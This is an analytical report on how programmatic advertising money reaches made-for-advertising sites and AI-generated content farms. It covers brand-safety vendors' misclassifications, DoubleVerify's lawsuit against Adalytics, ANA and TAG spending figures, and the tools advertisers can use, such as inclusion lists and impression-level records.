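Adalytics published a second report, *“AI” brand safety technology*, in August 2024, after an advertiser's agency, DSP and brand-safety vendor had all told the advertiser that its campaigns were 100% brand safe. Adalytics looked for ads on pages that marketers considered plainly unsuitable, and found ads for companies such as Microsoft and Disney on pages with racist or pornographic titles. Most of these pages were on Fandom, which hosts reference sites written by fans. The sites were not content farms, so the report is evidence of how well vendors read pages, but it does not test how well they detect machine-written sites.

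Many of the ads contained code from DoubleVerify or IAS, but the code might have been measuring viewability rather than brand safety. IAS's ratings, which anyone can read in a page's code, are stronger evidence of misclassification. IAS rated one page whose title was a racial slur as "very low" risk in all seven categories, including the one that appears to cover hate speech. It rated a CNN article about a space capsule as "high" risk in the category that appears to cover adult content.

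DoubleVerify called the results "entirely manufactured" because Adalytics had searched for racist terms. It said an advertiser can approve a publisher such as Fandom regardless of how DoubleVerify labels its pages, and that the code in the screenshots it had received belonged to services for publishers, not advertisers. IAS also said the report had confused publisher code with advertiser code and ignored advertisers' settings, according to Campaign Asia.

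The objection about scale is fair, since a search for the worst pages can't show how often ads appear on them, and Adalytics made no claim about that. The explanation about publisher services is less complete. An IKEA ad on a page calling for lynchings included a DSP billing reference that appeared to show a charge for DoubleVerify's brand-safety service. IKEA might have approved Fandom anyway, but the reference suggests that at least some of these advertisers were paying for protection. Neither reply explains IAS's rating of the page with the slur in its title.

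DoubleVerify also said that no customer had raised concerns about the accuracy of its categories. But AdExchanger's *Adalytics Report Challenges Verifiers And Pubs That Claim 100% Brand-Safe Media* reported that half a dozen agency buyers and marketers had serious doubts about vendors' labels. Digiday asked both companies whether they analysed individual pages and how often they visited them, and neither answered directly. Both held brand-safety certificates from TAG at the time, and the Media Rating Council, which accredits companies that measure advertising, had accredited DoubleVerify's brand-safety service. Those certificates evidently don't guarantee that every page has the right label.

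### DoubleVerify's lawsuit against Adalytics

In 2025, DoubleVerify sued Adalytics over a third report, published that March, which found that ads were served to bots even where DoubleVerify's code was present. DoubleVerify says the report misled readers by ignoring the company's work after the bid, when it removes bot visits from the bill. The Media Rating Council made a similar criticism, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*. According to MediaPost's *Adalytics To Judge*, Adalytics argued that DoubleVerify did not dispute the report's main finding, that ads from DoubleVerify's customers had been served to bots.

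In April 2026, a federal judge in Maryland allowed most of DoubleVerify's case against Adalytics to continue, including claims of false advertising and defamation by implication. At this stage the judge had to assume that DoubleVerify's factual allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't settle whether Adalytics's report was misleading. Tushnet notes that the judge was sceptical of some of the arguments. Adalytics sells a competing service, which gives it a reason to publicise DoubleVerify's failures. But few other outsiders test these vendors, and a large damages award might discourage them.

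### Who pays the vendors

DoubleVerify charges most advertisers a fixed fee per thousand impressions. *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's third-quarter 2026 revenue.

| Source of revenue | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers, for checks before buying | $117.6 million | 57% |
| Advertisers, for measuring ads bought directly from publishers and platforms | $69.1 million | 34% |
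| Publishers and selling platforms | $18.9 million | 9% |

With a fixed fee, a vendor earns more by measuring more ads. In that quarter, the number of ads DoubleVerify measured rose by 11% while the average fee fell by 2%. A vendor paid this way loses fees when a customer moves money from cheap sites to more expensive ones, as in the shoe company's budget.

A vendor still has a reason to find farms if customers would otherwise leave, or if it can charge for a new category. If it charged a flat price, it also wouldn't lose fees by finding them. FouAnalytics, another verification company, offers unlimited checks for $2 million a year, but at the assumed fee of ten cents per thousand impressions, this is cheaper only for an advertiser that buys more than 20 billion impressions a year.

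Payments from sellers create a separate conflict of interest, because a publisher that pays for a vendor's tools also wants favourable labels. Fandom listed both DoubleVerify and IAS as partners. These payments make up 9% of DoubleVerify's revenue, much less than advertisers' payments, and there is no direct evidence that they changed a rating. Outsiders will soon have fewer figures to judge such conflicts by. IAS no longer has to publish accounts now that a private equity firm has bought it, and DoubleVerify will stop publishing them once its sale to Nielsen's owner closes, which it expects by early 2027.

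### What keyword blocking costs real news

Many advertisers also use keyword lists to keep their ads off pages that contain words such as "killed" or "shooting". These lists block serious reporting along with offensive pages, and can even block an article about a basketball player's shooting. They can also miss offensive pages. Adalytics found an ad on a Fandom page with an obscene title, and the ad's code appeared to include a charge for IAS's keyword blocking.

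IAS's ratings had similar errors, although labels based on a page's meaning should have fewer of them. IAS gave a *Washington Post* article about workplace injuries a medium rating in what appeared to be its violence category, and an article about pumpkin spice lattes a medium rating for alcohol. Arielle Garcia of Check My Ads told Campaign Asia that such labels put publishers of harmless content at risk of losing advertising.

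A hypothetical example shows how keyword blocking can change which articles are worth publishing. A news story that cost $50 to write gets 10,000 page views, with six ads on each page at $1.50 per thousand. It earns $90. If advertisers that block the word "killed" leave 40% of the slots empty, it earns $54. If weaker competition among advertisers also lowers the price of the remaining slots by 10%, it earns $48.60, and the publisher loses money. A generated recipe that cost $2.25 and gets the same number of views contains no blocked words, so it still earns $90.

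Blocking news can also send more money to content farms. The ANA's analysis found effectively no AI slop on known publishers' sites, but classified 3.7% of impressions on unknown domains as slop. If keyword lists moved a million impressions from established newspapers to a typical mix of unknown domains, about 37,000 would appear on slop.

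## Why advertisers keep buying, and how they can buy more narrowly

Most advertisers don't choose to appear on content farms. They set a budget, an audience and a price, and the DSP buys whatever ad space fits. ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023) tracked $123 million that 21 of its members spent between September 2022 and January 2023. Their ads ran on an average of 44,000 websites and apps, and one advertiser's ran on 222,534. Checking 44,000 sites for one minute each would take one person about 18 working weeks.

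Few companies try. In an ANA survey that autumn, 46% of respondents tracked how many sites a typical campaign used, and 21% tracked how much they bought on MFA sites. AdExchanger reported that some vendors objected to the study's choice of advertisers. The study's sample was unusual because 46 of the 67 companies that wanted to take part could not get the necessary records. The 21 that could were probably more careful than most.

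### Why cheap, viewable space wins

Survey respondents also ranked the measures that mattered most to them. Brand safety, viewability and invalid traffic came first, followed by reach and CPM, all ahead of return on spending. MFA sites score well on the first three and cost 25% less than others, so a bidding algorithm with those targets will buy ad space on them even when it works as intended.

Agencies can have the same incentive. Kroll, an investigations firm that conducted 35 interviews for ANA, found that advertisers often tie an agency's performance pay to the savings it makes. Suppose the shoe company offers its agency a bonus for lowering the average CPM. Ordinary sites charge $4 and MFA sites charge $3. If the agency moves 30% of the impressions to MFA sites, the average falls to $3.70, a saving of 7.5%, and the agency gets its bonus. But if ads on MFA sites produce half as many sales,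 in line with Jounce Media's estimate, the campaign's total sales fall by 15% and each sale costs about 9% more.

Kroll mostly interviewed people at ad-technology companies, who have a reason to blame their customers for wanting low prices. But the prices in the study support that explanation. Half of the impressions cost $3 or less per thousand. Paying more would not have solved the problem by itself, because ANA found almost no correlation between the price of ad space and the share of impressions that were viewable and seen by people.

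An advertiser can find out where its ads ran by asking its DSP for a standard report, but more detailed records are harder to get. The advertiser usually contracts only with its agency, which contracts with the DSP, which contracts with the exchange, so the advertiser may have no right to the exchange's records. Finance staff often check the invoices without involving marketing. Some of Kroll's sources also recognised that a company that knows where its money goes has a responsibility to act, which gives it a reason not to ask.

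### What companies knew about misinformation sites

In *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* (*Nature*, 2024), Ahmad, Sen and colleagues tested whether companies know what they fund and whether their customers care. The study concerns misinformation sites, and its advertising data cover 2019 to 2021, before most automated content farms existed.

The researchers combined lists of misinformation sites from NewsGuard, the Global Disinformation Index and earlier studies with records from Moat Pro, a service that visited about 10,000 websites a day and noted the ads. This gave them 1,276 misinformation sites, 4,209 other sites and 42,595 advertisers. About three-quarters of the misinformation sites carried advertising. Depending on the industry, between 46% and 82% of companies had ads on at least one of these sites.

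The researchers also had weekly data for the 100 most active advertisers each year. In an average week, 79.8% of the companies that used automated ad platforms had ads on a misinformation site, compared with 7.74% of those that did not. This wasn't an experiment, and companies that use the platforms may also run larger campaigns, which would make their ads more likely to appear on at least one such site. The measure also counts a single ad the same as a million, so it shows how widespread the problem was but not how much money the sites received.

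To study consumers, the team recruited 4,039 American internet users and gave each a one-in-five chance of a $25 gift card. Participants ranked six companies that sold fast food, food delivery or rides. They then read one of five pieces of information and chose again. In the control group, which read general facts about misinformation, 4% switched to another company's card.

| What participants learned | Increase in switching |
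|---|---|
| Their first choice had advertised on misinformation sites | 13 percentage points |
| The same, and that ad platforms make such placements far more likely | 10 points |
| A ranking of all six companies by how much they advertised there | 8 points |
| Only the fact about ad platforms | 3 points |

Telling people about the platforms' role therefore did little to excuse the company. When people who saw the ranking switched, they tended to choose companies that advertised less on misinformation sites. They gave up about 39% of the card's value to them, or $9.85, but they had only a one-in-five chance of winning, so the expected cost was about $2. More than 80% of participants kept their first choice even after learning where the company had advertised. The researchers did not check whether those who switched still avoided the company months later.

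Consumers' reactions could still matter to companies because so many people buy from them. In *The Role of Advertisers and Platforms in Monetizing Misinformation* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, fewer than 30% of participants reported using any of the misinformation sites they were asked about, but over 95% had bought from at least one of the six companies in the past year.

The researchers then surveyed 442 managers and executives who had taken courses at Stanford or Carnegie Mellon. Only 20% thought their own company's ads had recently appeared on misinformation sites. Nearly three-quarters asked the researchers to check. Among those who asked and whose companies were in the data, about 81% worked for companies that had advertised on such sites. Because these managers chose to be checked, the figure may not hold for all 442, but it suggests that many were mistaken about where their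 companies' ads appeared.

Only 18% of the managers signed up for a 15-minute session on how to avoid these sites. Ahmad and colleagues also told half of the managers that companies using ad platforms were about ten times more likely to appear on misinformation sites. Overall, this did not increase demand for information about which platforms placed ads there least often, but demand rose by 36 percentage points among 68 managers who thought their company had not advertised there but were unsure. The researchers call that result exploratory because the group was small and they had not planned the comparison in advance.

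Managers probably know as little about content farms, because the same automated auctions place their ads there. The gift-card result is less likely to apply to content farms, because participants were reacting to false news.

### Exclusion lists and inclusion lists

An exclusion list names the sites where an advertiser's ads may not run. It reduces reach only slightly, since the advertiser can still buy everywhere else, but someone has to keep it up to date. ANA calls these lists "largely ineffective in practice" because new domains appear every day. General Motors had exclusion lists in 2018, but its ads still appeared repeatedly on questionable sites.

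ANA's own data suggest the lists are more useful than that. Of the money its members spent on known MFA sites, 98% went to 500 of them. Blocking those 500 would have stopped nearly all of that spending until the owners moved to new domains. Content farms may be harder to list, because their articles are so cheap to produce that owners can easily replace a blocked site.

An inclusion list names the only sites where ads may run, so a new farm is blocked from the start. In 2017, JPMorgan Chase cut the number of sites showing its ads from 400,000 a month to between 5,000 and 10,000, with little change in its costs or results. General Motors, whose ads had run on more than 800,000 web properties, tested lists of 15,000 and 4,000 and saw no harm. The companies could give up so many sites because most had shown few of their ads. About 28,000 properties had accounted for 99% of General Motors' impressions.

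Listing the busiest sites would not be enough. In ANA's study, MFA sites had 21% of impressions, while all the sites outside the busiest 3,000 together had only 14%. If these figures are comparable (ANA calculated the MFA share from part of its data), at least a third of the MFA impressions must have been on the busiest 3,000 sites.

Someone therefore has to vet the list. ANA suggests starting with 75 to 100 trusted sellers, such as the publisher Hearst, and updating the list every month. Together, these sellers offer thousands of sites. Vetters can still make mistakes, and ANA gives the example of Herald Weekly, an AI-generated MFA site with a name like a respected newspaper's. An advertiser that had approved Silicon Canals before Brown Brothers Media bought it could also have kept paying after the sale.

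Avoiding MFA sites should raise prices only slightly. If they supply 21% of impressions at a 25% discount, excluding them raises the average CPM by about 5.5%, so the same budget buys about 5% fewer impressions. This assumes other sites don't raise their prices as demand for them grows. Avoiding AI slop might save money, since the July 2026 analysis found that verified impressions cost more on slop than on clean sites.

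### Private marketplaces

A private marketplace is an auction limited to invited buyers and selected sites. Buyers often pay extra for it because they expect better sites, but ANA found that whether they got them depended on how many sites the deal included. The last column of the table shows the price divided by the share of impressions that ran outside MFA sites, on the assumption that MFA impressions are worthless.

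| Sites in the deal | CPM | Share of impressions on MFA sites | Cost per thousand impressions elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | $6.03 | 0.02% | $6.03 |
| 11 to 500 | $8.49 | 1.3% | $8.60 |
| More than 500 | $5.52 | 19.8% | $6.88 |
| Open auction | $2.75 | 26.8% | $3.76 |

The largest private deals cost twice as much as the open auction and had nearly as many MFA impressions. Tom Triscari, who advised ANA on the study, compares them to the mortgage bundles behind the 2008 financial crisis, in which good loans disguised bad ones. An advertiser can check a deal by asking its DSP for a report listing every site in it.

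Even if MFA impressions are worth nothing, the open auction is the cheapest way to reach people on other sites. The comparison is somewhat unfair to private deals because they can include television and special ad formats. Still, an advertiser that wants ordinary banners may do better with an inclusion list in the open auction than with an expensive private deal. Many advertisers have chosen private deals instead. Private marketplaces received 41% of spending in the 2023 study and 81.6% in the third quarter of 2025, according to ANA (2025), although the later figure covers a different group of advertisers.

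### Fewer exchanges

The advertisers in the 2023 study bought through an average of 19 exchanges each. Eight of the 25 largest exchanges had almost no spending on MFA sites, while on one exchange 71% of spending went to them. An advertiser can therefore avoid many MFA sites at once by unticking an exchange in its DSP. It would lose little reach, because each of the busiest sites sold its space through six to 18 exchanges. The ANA recommends that advertisers keep five to seven exchanges.

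It also recommends buying from exchanges that deal directly with the site. Each resale adds a fee and another point where an inclusion list can fail. Direct access varied by exchange, from 13% to 97% of the space sold.

Advertisers can choose exchanges with little work, but they need a large budget to negotiate with them. Jounce Media estimates that an advertiser spending less than $50 million a year probably has no leverage over an exchange, so most companies have to rely on their agency.

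### Impression-level records

A DSP can supply a record of every impression, including its time and price. The advertiser can match these records with those of its brand-safety vendor and compare the sites with a current list of MFA sites. This is the most thorough check available because it can reveal ads on sites that an inclusion list should have blocked.

It also takes the most work. The average advertiser in the study had 1.7 billion impressions to process, and most companies that wanted to join could not get their records. ANA suggests starting with only the data from the DSP and the vendor.

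ANA recommends that advertisers track TrueCPM, the cost per thousand impressions that meet their standards. If a thousand impressions cost $5 and 80% of them qualify, the TrueCPM is $6.25. In the 2023 study, an impression qualified by default if it was measurable, viewable and seen by a person. MFA sites do well on all three, so an advertiser that tried only to lower its TrueCPM could buy more from them. Fiducia's current benchmark for ANA avoids this by excluding MFA sites.

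One large consumer-goods company in ANA's report reduced its viewable TrueCPM by 28% in five months after moving money to better-performing exchanges. The report compares the company only with its own earlier results, so market changes may explain part of the fall. A lower viewable TrueCPM also doesn't show that the company bought less from MFA sites.

### Contract terms

An advertiser may need a new contract with its agency before it can use some of these tools. Reed Smith, a law firm that worked on ANA's study, recommends that the contract include:

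- a right to audit the agency and see its transaction data
- written rules on MFA sites, with remedies if the agency breaks them
- the inclusion list and a requirement to buy directly

Reed Smith also advises advertisers to hold vendors of MFA-blocking tools responsible when the tools fail, for example by requiring replacement ads or compensation. This would have helped the companies whose ads appeared on MFA sites that their vendor had already identified, if they had paid for blocking as well as measurement.

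These terms take lawyers' time to negotiate, and a small client may not be able to get them. An advertiser that contracts directly with a DSP may also lose the agency's bulk discount. A consumer-goods company that contracted directly told ANA that good prices were harder to negotiate alone.

The contract should also change how the agency earns its bonus. If the shoe company's agency stopped buying from MFA sites, the average CPM would rise from $3.70 back to $4. If the old target remained, the agency would lose money by following the new rules.

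### Does narrower buying increase sales?

Some of the savings from cheap sites are real, so buying more narrowly is worthwhile only if ads work better elsewhere. If ad space on made-for-advertising (MFA) sites costs 25% less, avoiding it saves money only if ads there are less than 75% as effective as ads on ordinary sites.

Jounce Media's estimate of at least 50% fewer sales would easily pass that test. But tracking software can credit an ad with a sale that would have happened anyway. If MFA sites attract people who were already less likely to buy, ads there will look less effective than they are.

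Shehu, Abou Nabout and Clement (2021), in *The Risk of Programmatic Advertising*, compared ads on high- and low-quality websites. Ads meant to produce an immediate response got fewer clicks on low-quality sites, especially ads for premium brands. Ads meant to improve a brand's image made people think less of the brand when they appeared there, but only if it was a premium brand. Site quality did not affect brand awareness. A maker of expensive running shoes would therefore have more reason to avoid poor sites than a discount shop. None of these results concern sales.

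*The Effect of News Article Quality on Ad Consumption* (2023) reports an experiment in a news app that found small benefits from better articles. Android users in the test group clicked on 3.17% more ads, and their rate of conversions (the actions an advertiser wants, such as purchases) rose by 4.27%. If quality made no more difference than that on the open web, MFA space at a 25% discount would be a bargain. But the result may not apply to MFA pages, because the app kept its own layout, while an MFA page may surround each ad with seven others.

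The ad industry reports larger effects. The Trade Desk, which runs a large DSP, and the consultancy PA Consulting found that ads in "premium" media raised people's intention to buy by 40%. In the experiment, described in The Trade Desk's *The Premium Payoff* (2026), people were shown ads on highly and poorly rated television, audio and digital services. But people who say they intend to buy often don't, and a DSP that takes a share of spending earns more when its customers buy expensive space.

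Chase and General Motors came closest to testing inclusion lists directly, and both reported that results stayed about the same. This is good evidence that a large advertiser can drop most sites without hurting its results, but not that doing so will increase sales. The ANA estimates that better buying would make ad spending about 20% more productive, but its model counts viewable impressions and assumes prices stay the same.

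An advertiser could test how an inclusion list affects its sales by randomly dividing cities into two groups, using the list in one and buying broadly in the other. If it spent the same amount per person in both groups, any lasting difference in sales would be due to the list. It would need many cities, because sales also vary for other reasons.

### What happens to small publishers

The main objection to inclusion lists is that they favour large publishers. A buyer who starts with 100 well-known sellers will leave out most local newspapers, specialist blogs and new sites, however good they are. A preference for direct sales further disadvantages small sites that can sell only through an intermediary.

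Suppose a local newspaper has 200,000 page views a month and shows six ads on each page at $1.50 per thousand ads. It earns $1,800 a month. If the advertisers behind half of that income adopt lists of approved sites that omit the paper, it could lose up to $900 a month, depending on how many other advertisers take their place.

ANA warns advertisers who cut the number of sites they use to treat small and minority-owned publishers fairly. It suggests they could spend 95% of their money through inclusion lists and 5% in the open auction, where they can find new sites to add. The average advertiser in the study spent about $6 million, so 5% would be about $300,000. Spread evenly over 39,000 unlisted sites, that is less than $8 each. Spending in the open auction might help an advertiser discover a good local newspaper, but it would do little to support one that the advertiser never reviews.

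Shared lists of vetted local news sites would help more. At 15 minutes a site, reviewing 2,000 local newspapers would take 500 hours. That is a lot for one advertiser, but a group of 50 could split the work into ten hours each. Advertisers could also approve a local-newspaper intermediary with a clean record, such as TownNews.

Whoever keeps such a list would need to publish its standards and let any site apply. Otherwise, a new local paper could be left off because nobody had heard of it. Reviewers would also have to recheck the listed papers regularly, in case any had changed owners.

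## How much money reaches these sites, and whether it is falling

ANA's figures suggest that less money now reaches these sites, at least from the large advertisers that share their records, which is consistent with more careful buying. MFA sites took 15% of spending in the 2023 study and about 1% in early 2026. Meanwhile, the companies that track machine-written sites keep finding more of them. Nobody has measured how much advertising money goes to automated content farms as a whole, so any total has to come from studies of overlapping groups of sites.

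### ANA's figures for MFA sites

In ANA's 2023 study, MFA sites accounted for 21% of impressions and 15% of the $123 million that 21 companies spent, or about $18 million. ANA first estimated from this that advertisers worldwide spent $13 billion a year on MFA sites, and later cut the estimate to $10.1 billion. Both estimates depend on other advertisers having bought in much the same way as those 21.

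ANA's later benchmarks, for which DeepSee has supplied the MFA labels, show much lower shares.

| Period | Advertisers supplying data | Spending | MFA share, average | MFA share, median advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to January 2023 | 21 | $123 million | 15% | – |
| First quarter of 2025 | 23 | $242 million | 0.4% to 0.6% | 2.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 21 | $146 million | 0.6% | 0.8% |
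| Third quarter of 2025 | 21 | $142 million | 0.5% | 0.39% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 35 | $142 million | 0.4% | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | 66 | $160 million | 1.1% | – |

The averages since 2025 understate spending on MFA sites. ANA starts with the whole budget and subtracts fees, then fraudulent, unmeasurable and out-of-view impressions, and only then MFA, so an MFA ad that never appeared on screen counts as out of view rather than as MFA. The median is the MFA share of all spending by the advertiser in the middle of the ranking. ANA (2025) compared the median of 0.8% directly with the earlier 15%, although the two figures are measured differently.

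A fairer comparison still shows a very large fall. In the third quarter of 2025, according to ANA, MFA sites took 1.40% of spending in open auctions and 0.41% in private marketplaces. Given how the advertisers divided their web and app budgets between the two, MFA sites took about 0.75% overall. With television left out of the later figure, the advertisers in each period spent about $24 million a month. The amount going to MFA sites fell from about $3.7 million a month to about $0.2 million.

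The move to private marketplaces explains little of this decline. If the advertisers had bought everything in open auctions in 2025, the MFA share would still have been only 1.4%. Advertisers also became more selective within open auctions. The median advertiser ran ads on 53,799 domains and apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 26,372 in the third. Some site owners may also have changed their layouts until DeepSee no longer classed their sites as MFA, in which case part of the money still reaches them.

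ANA's estimate of total waste rose even as spending on MFA sites fell. MediaPost's *ANA Finds Programmatic 'Waste' Has Increased 34% In Two Years* reports that MFA sites made up two-thirds of the waste in ANA's first report, in June 2023. By August 2025 they were a very small part of it, but the total had grown to $26.8 billion. Much of the remaining waste came from ads that were out of view or that nobody could measure, many of them on connected television.

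### The rise in early 2026

The average MFA share rose from 0.4% to 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026. But the number of advertisers supplying data also rose, from 35 to 66, so the increase may reflect which advertisers joined. ANA (2026) called AI slop an emerging type of MFA that advertisers need to keep working against.

If the original 35 again spent $142 million and kept their MFA share at 0.4%, the newcomers would have spent the other $18 million, and an MFA share of 6.6% among them would produce the whole increase. That share is well within the range ANA has found between advertisers. The larger group also seems to have spent a larger share in open auctions, since private marketplaces received about 62% of its spending, compared with 81.6% two quarters earlier.

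Advertisers who bought carefully in other respects still spent money on MFA sites. In the ANA report for that quarter, the half of advertisers with the best overall results lost a larger share of their spending to MFA sites (1.1%) than the other half did (0.8%). This may be because the report subtracts MFA spending after it subtracts unmeasurable and out-of-view ads. The weaker half lost far more to those ads, some of which presumably ran on MFA sites.

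The benchmark for the second quarter of 2026 does not show whether the rise continued. Fiducia announced that a record 45.1% of spending had reached impressions that met all of ANA's standards, but gave no separate figure for MFA.

### The advertisers that still spend heavily

Some advertisers spend a much larger share of their money on MFA sites than the median. In the second quarter of 2025, the median share was 0.8%, but one advertiser spent 28.7%. In the third quarter, the highest share was 27.4%, and 25% of advertisers spent at least 3.3%.

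The advertiser that spent 27.4% of its web and app budget on MFA sites probably had a fairly small budget. All 21 advertisers together spent about $550,000 on MFA sites that quarter (0.75% of the $73 million they spent on the web and apps). Even if this one advertiser accounted for all of that, it spent at most about $2 million on the web and apps, compared with an average of $3.5 million across the 21.

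This matters for estimating the whole market, because most advertisers are far smaller than ANA's participants and have nobody to check where their ads run. Their MFA share could be much closer to 27% than to 0.39%. ANA's figures can't show whether it is, since its participants are probably more careful than most.

The remaining MFA spending is concentrated on less popular sites. ANA found no MFA sites among the 100 publishers and apps that received the most money. Publishers and apps outside the top 3,000 received 5.6% of all spending but about 42% of MFA spending (calculated from ANA's figures).

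### How much goes to AI slop

The closest thing to a measurement of spending on content farms is the July 2026 analysis by TAG, ANA and Fiducia, which put AI slop at 1.3% to 2.4% of open-web programmatic spending in the first quarter of 2026. The higher figure comes from DeepSee, which classified whole domains. The lower figure comes from Mobian, a company that analyses web pages, which evaluated individual pages as a visitor would see them, with people checking the pages it flagged.

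TAG gives a 99% confidence interval of 0.98% to 1.56% for the page-level result. DeepSee's domain-level estimate of 2.4% is well outside that range, so judging domains instead of pages changes the result more than sampling error does. If a site publishes both slop and acceptable articles, DeepSee's method counts either all of the site's money or none of it.

DeepSee's method covered $33.97 million of spending, of which 1.3% to 2.4%, or between $440,000 and $815,000, went to slop in three months. If the sites received 62 cents of each dollar, as in the shoe company's budget, they earned between about $270,000 and $505,000. The analysis identified 11,552 slop domains, so the average domain earned $24 to $44 from these advertisers in the quarter, enough to pay for roughly 10 to 20 articles at $2.25 each. A few large networks probably earned most of the money, and other advertisers were paying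 the same sites.

The shares again varied widely, from 0.11% of one advertiser's spending to 13.84% of another's. The exchange accounts for part of the difference. Slop reached 4% to 8% on smaller exchanges and on those that specialise in native ads, which resemble the articles around them.

TAG describes the slop share as "on par" with the 1.1% for MFA sites, but the two percentages have different bases. The MFA figure is a share of all programmatic spending, and 47.5% of that went to connected television, which has almost no MFA sites. Without television, the MFA share would be about 2.1%. TAG's slop share also overlaps with MFA, since 88% of slop is MFA. If the same proportion holds for spending, sites that are both slop and MFA received between 1.1% and 2.1% of open-web money, or between half and nearly all of the MFA total. The true proportion is probably lower, because ANA's average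 leaves out many MFA ads. Still, machine-written sites seem to have been a large part of the MFA business by early 2026.

### More farms and more ad requests

The number of known content farms has grown quickly since April 2023, when NewsGuard identified 49, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. NewsGuard had found 150 by the time it launched a public tracker, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard To Track AI-Generated Misinformation*. The count reached 3,006 in March 2026, when NewsGuard said it was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, still gave that count in the tracker's 17 March update. If growth continued at that rate, the total would have reached about 5,600 to 7,400 by early December.

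Some of this growth comes from better searching. In 2023, NewsGuard's analysts looked for phrases that chatbots often produce, so they mostly found sites whose owners had forgotten to delete them. By 2026, Pangram's software could test any article. NewsGuard also said its total had more than doubled in a year, which could mean it added an average of as few as about 125 sites a month. The jump to 300 or more may therefore include older farms that the new software was the first to detect.

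Other counts are much higher because they cover more than news. DeepSee's list of AI slop domains had 221,194 entries, about 19 times the number that the July analysis found in advertisers' records. Many of these domains may have no visitors or no ads, or may sell ad space only to advertisers outside the benchmark.

DoubleVerify counts the ad requests that slop pages send, which is a better measure of business activity than a list of domains. Requests rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September, about 4.5 times as many. Flynn and Fischer also reported that traffic to slop sites quadrupled in the year to the second quarter. Since the number of sites rose more than fivefold, the average site had at least a fifth less traffic than a year earlier. New farms may be competing for the same visitors, or DoubleVerify may have started to find smaller ones.

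### What 834 million requests could earn

The table shows what the slop sites would have earned in September under different assumptions about the fill rate and the price they received.

| Fill rate | CPM kept by the site | Revenue per month |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.00 | $0.4 million |
| 90% | $1.50 | $1.1 million |
| 90% | $3.00 | $2.3 million |

The $3 in the last row comes from the July analysis. Advertisers paid $7.08 per thousand verified impressions on slop, and about 70% of slop impressions were graded premium. If the premium impressions were the verified ones, advertisers paid about $5 per thousand slop impressions overall, and the sites kept about $3 of that.

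Even $2.3 million a month is only about $28 million a year, far less than the $10.1 billion that ANA once estimated for MFA sites. But DoubleVerify's count seems to cover only a small part of the business. Brown Brothers Media claimed 50 million page views a month. With six ads on each page, it alone would have sent 300 million requests a month, more than a third of DoubleVerify's September total for all slop sites.

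The other comparison uses the advertisers in ANA's benchmark, who paid slop sites about $90,000 to $170,000 a month after fees in the first quarter, according to the July analysis. DoubleVerify's 184 million requests in January would have brought in $92,000 on the table's lowest assumptions, or $248,000 at a 90% fill rate and $1.50 per thousand impressions. If both estimates were right, at most 66 advertisers would have supplied at least a third, and possibly all, of the combined income of the slop sites DoubleVerify could see. That is hard to believe, because so many other companies buy ads through the same auctions.

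The count misses any farm that DoubleVerify has not labelled and any request that doesn't pass through a system it monitors. Small businesses that buy through Google Ads rarely pay for a verification service, so DoubleVerify may miss most of their purchases. These businesses may be important customers of the farms, since Rocky Moss of DeepSee thought such advertisers were probably paying for the ads on DreamScheme. But if DoubleVerify counts the same slot once for each exchange that offers it, fewer than 834 million ads were for sale.

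A rough estimate based on spending is dozens of times larger than the one based on ad requests. ANA puts the worldwide programmatic market at $123 billion, including television and audio. If 42.3% of that went to the web, as in ANA's benchmark for early 2026, and slop sites received 1.3% to 2.4% of the web spending, advertisers would be spending between $0.7 billion and $1.2 billion a year on slop. This assumes that a small group of careful advertisers is typical of all advertisers, so the estimate could easily be wrong, and slop's true share could well be higher.

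### How spending can fall while the sites multiply

The two trends conflict less than they seem, partly because they cover different dates. ANA recorded the large fall between early 2023 and late 2025. DoubleVerify's monthly figures begin in January 2026, and ANA's figure rose in that quarter. Most of the increase in ad requests came later, in months for which ANA has published no MFA share.

The trends also concern different buyers. Large advertisers with inclusion lists can leave MFA sites almost entirely while the sites sell their space to companies that check less. With fewer bidders, the price and the fill rate should fall, but owners who get articles cheaply and don't pay for visitors can tolerate that, and may even open more sites in response. Requests would then rise faster than revenue, and revenue could fall even as the number of sites grew.

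Different definitions explain some of the remaining difference. A farm that has a tidy layout and doesn't pay for its visitors counts toward DoubleVerify's total but not ANA's MFA share. In the July analysis, 12% of slop fell outside the MFA label, which is too little to explain the whole difference. But that analysis covers only sites where ANA's advertisers bought space, and the proportion could be quite different among the sites they avoid.

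Everyone who publishes these figures also has some interest in them.

| Source | What it measures | Latest figure | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANA | MFA share of participants' spending | 1.1%, first quarter of 2026 | Wants more members to join its benchmark |
| TAG | AI slop's share of open-web spending | 1.3% to 2.4%, first quarter of 2026 | Certifies advertising companies |
| NewsGuard | Machine-written news and information sites | 3,006, March 2026 | Sells a list of them |
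| DoubleVerify | Ad requests from AI slop pages | 834 million, September 2026 | Sells tools for avoiding them |

ANA benefits if taking part in the benchmark appears to save advertisers money, and its partner Fiducia runs the platform that processes the data. NewsGuard and DoubleVerify benefit if the problem appears to be growing. DeepSee and Mobian, which supplied the classifications for the July analysis, also work for the advertising industry. These interests may affect which numbers the companies publish, though they don't make the numbers false. DoubleVerify, for example, has publicised the growth in requests without saying how many ended in a sale.

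### Earlier estimates

Older estimates have similar gaps. In 2019, the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that rates news sites for advertising companies, estimated that about 20,000 disinformation sites earned $235 million a year from advertising, or nearly $12,000 each. That estimate covers disinformation sites rather than content farms in general, and it predates cheap text generators.

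Over two months in 2023, NewsGuard found ads from 141 well-known brands on AI content farms. This showed how easily large companies' ads could end up on such sites, but not how much those companies paid.

Jounce Media, the research firm that studied MFA sites' layouts, has published the share of auctions that come from MFA sites. That share has the same weakness as a count of ad requests. A slideshow that reloads its banners every few seconds starts many auctions, so a site can increase its share without selling more ads.

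### The missing measurement

Nobody has published the total that exchanges and ad networks pay to automated content farms. Google and the other exchanges have records of what each account earned and usually which sites earned it. An exchange could match its payments against one of the existing lists of farms and report the sum every quarter, without naming any site or advertiser. That sum would include money from the small advertisers that ANA and DoubleVerify mostly miss, and would leave out ad requests that nobody bought.

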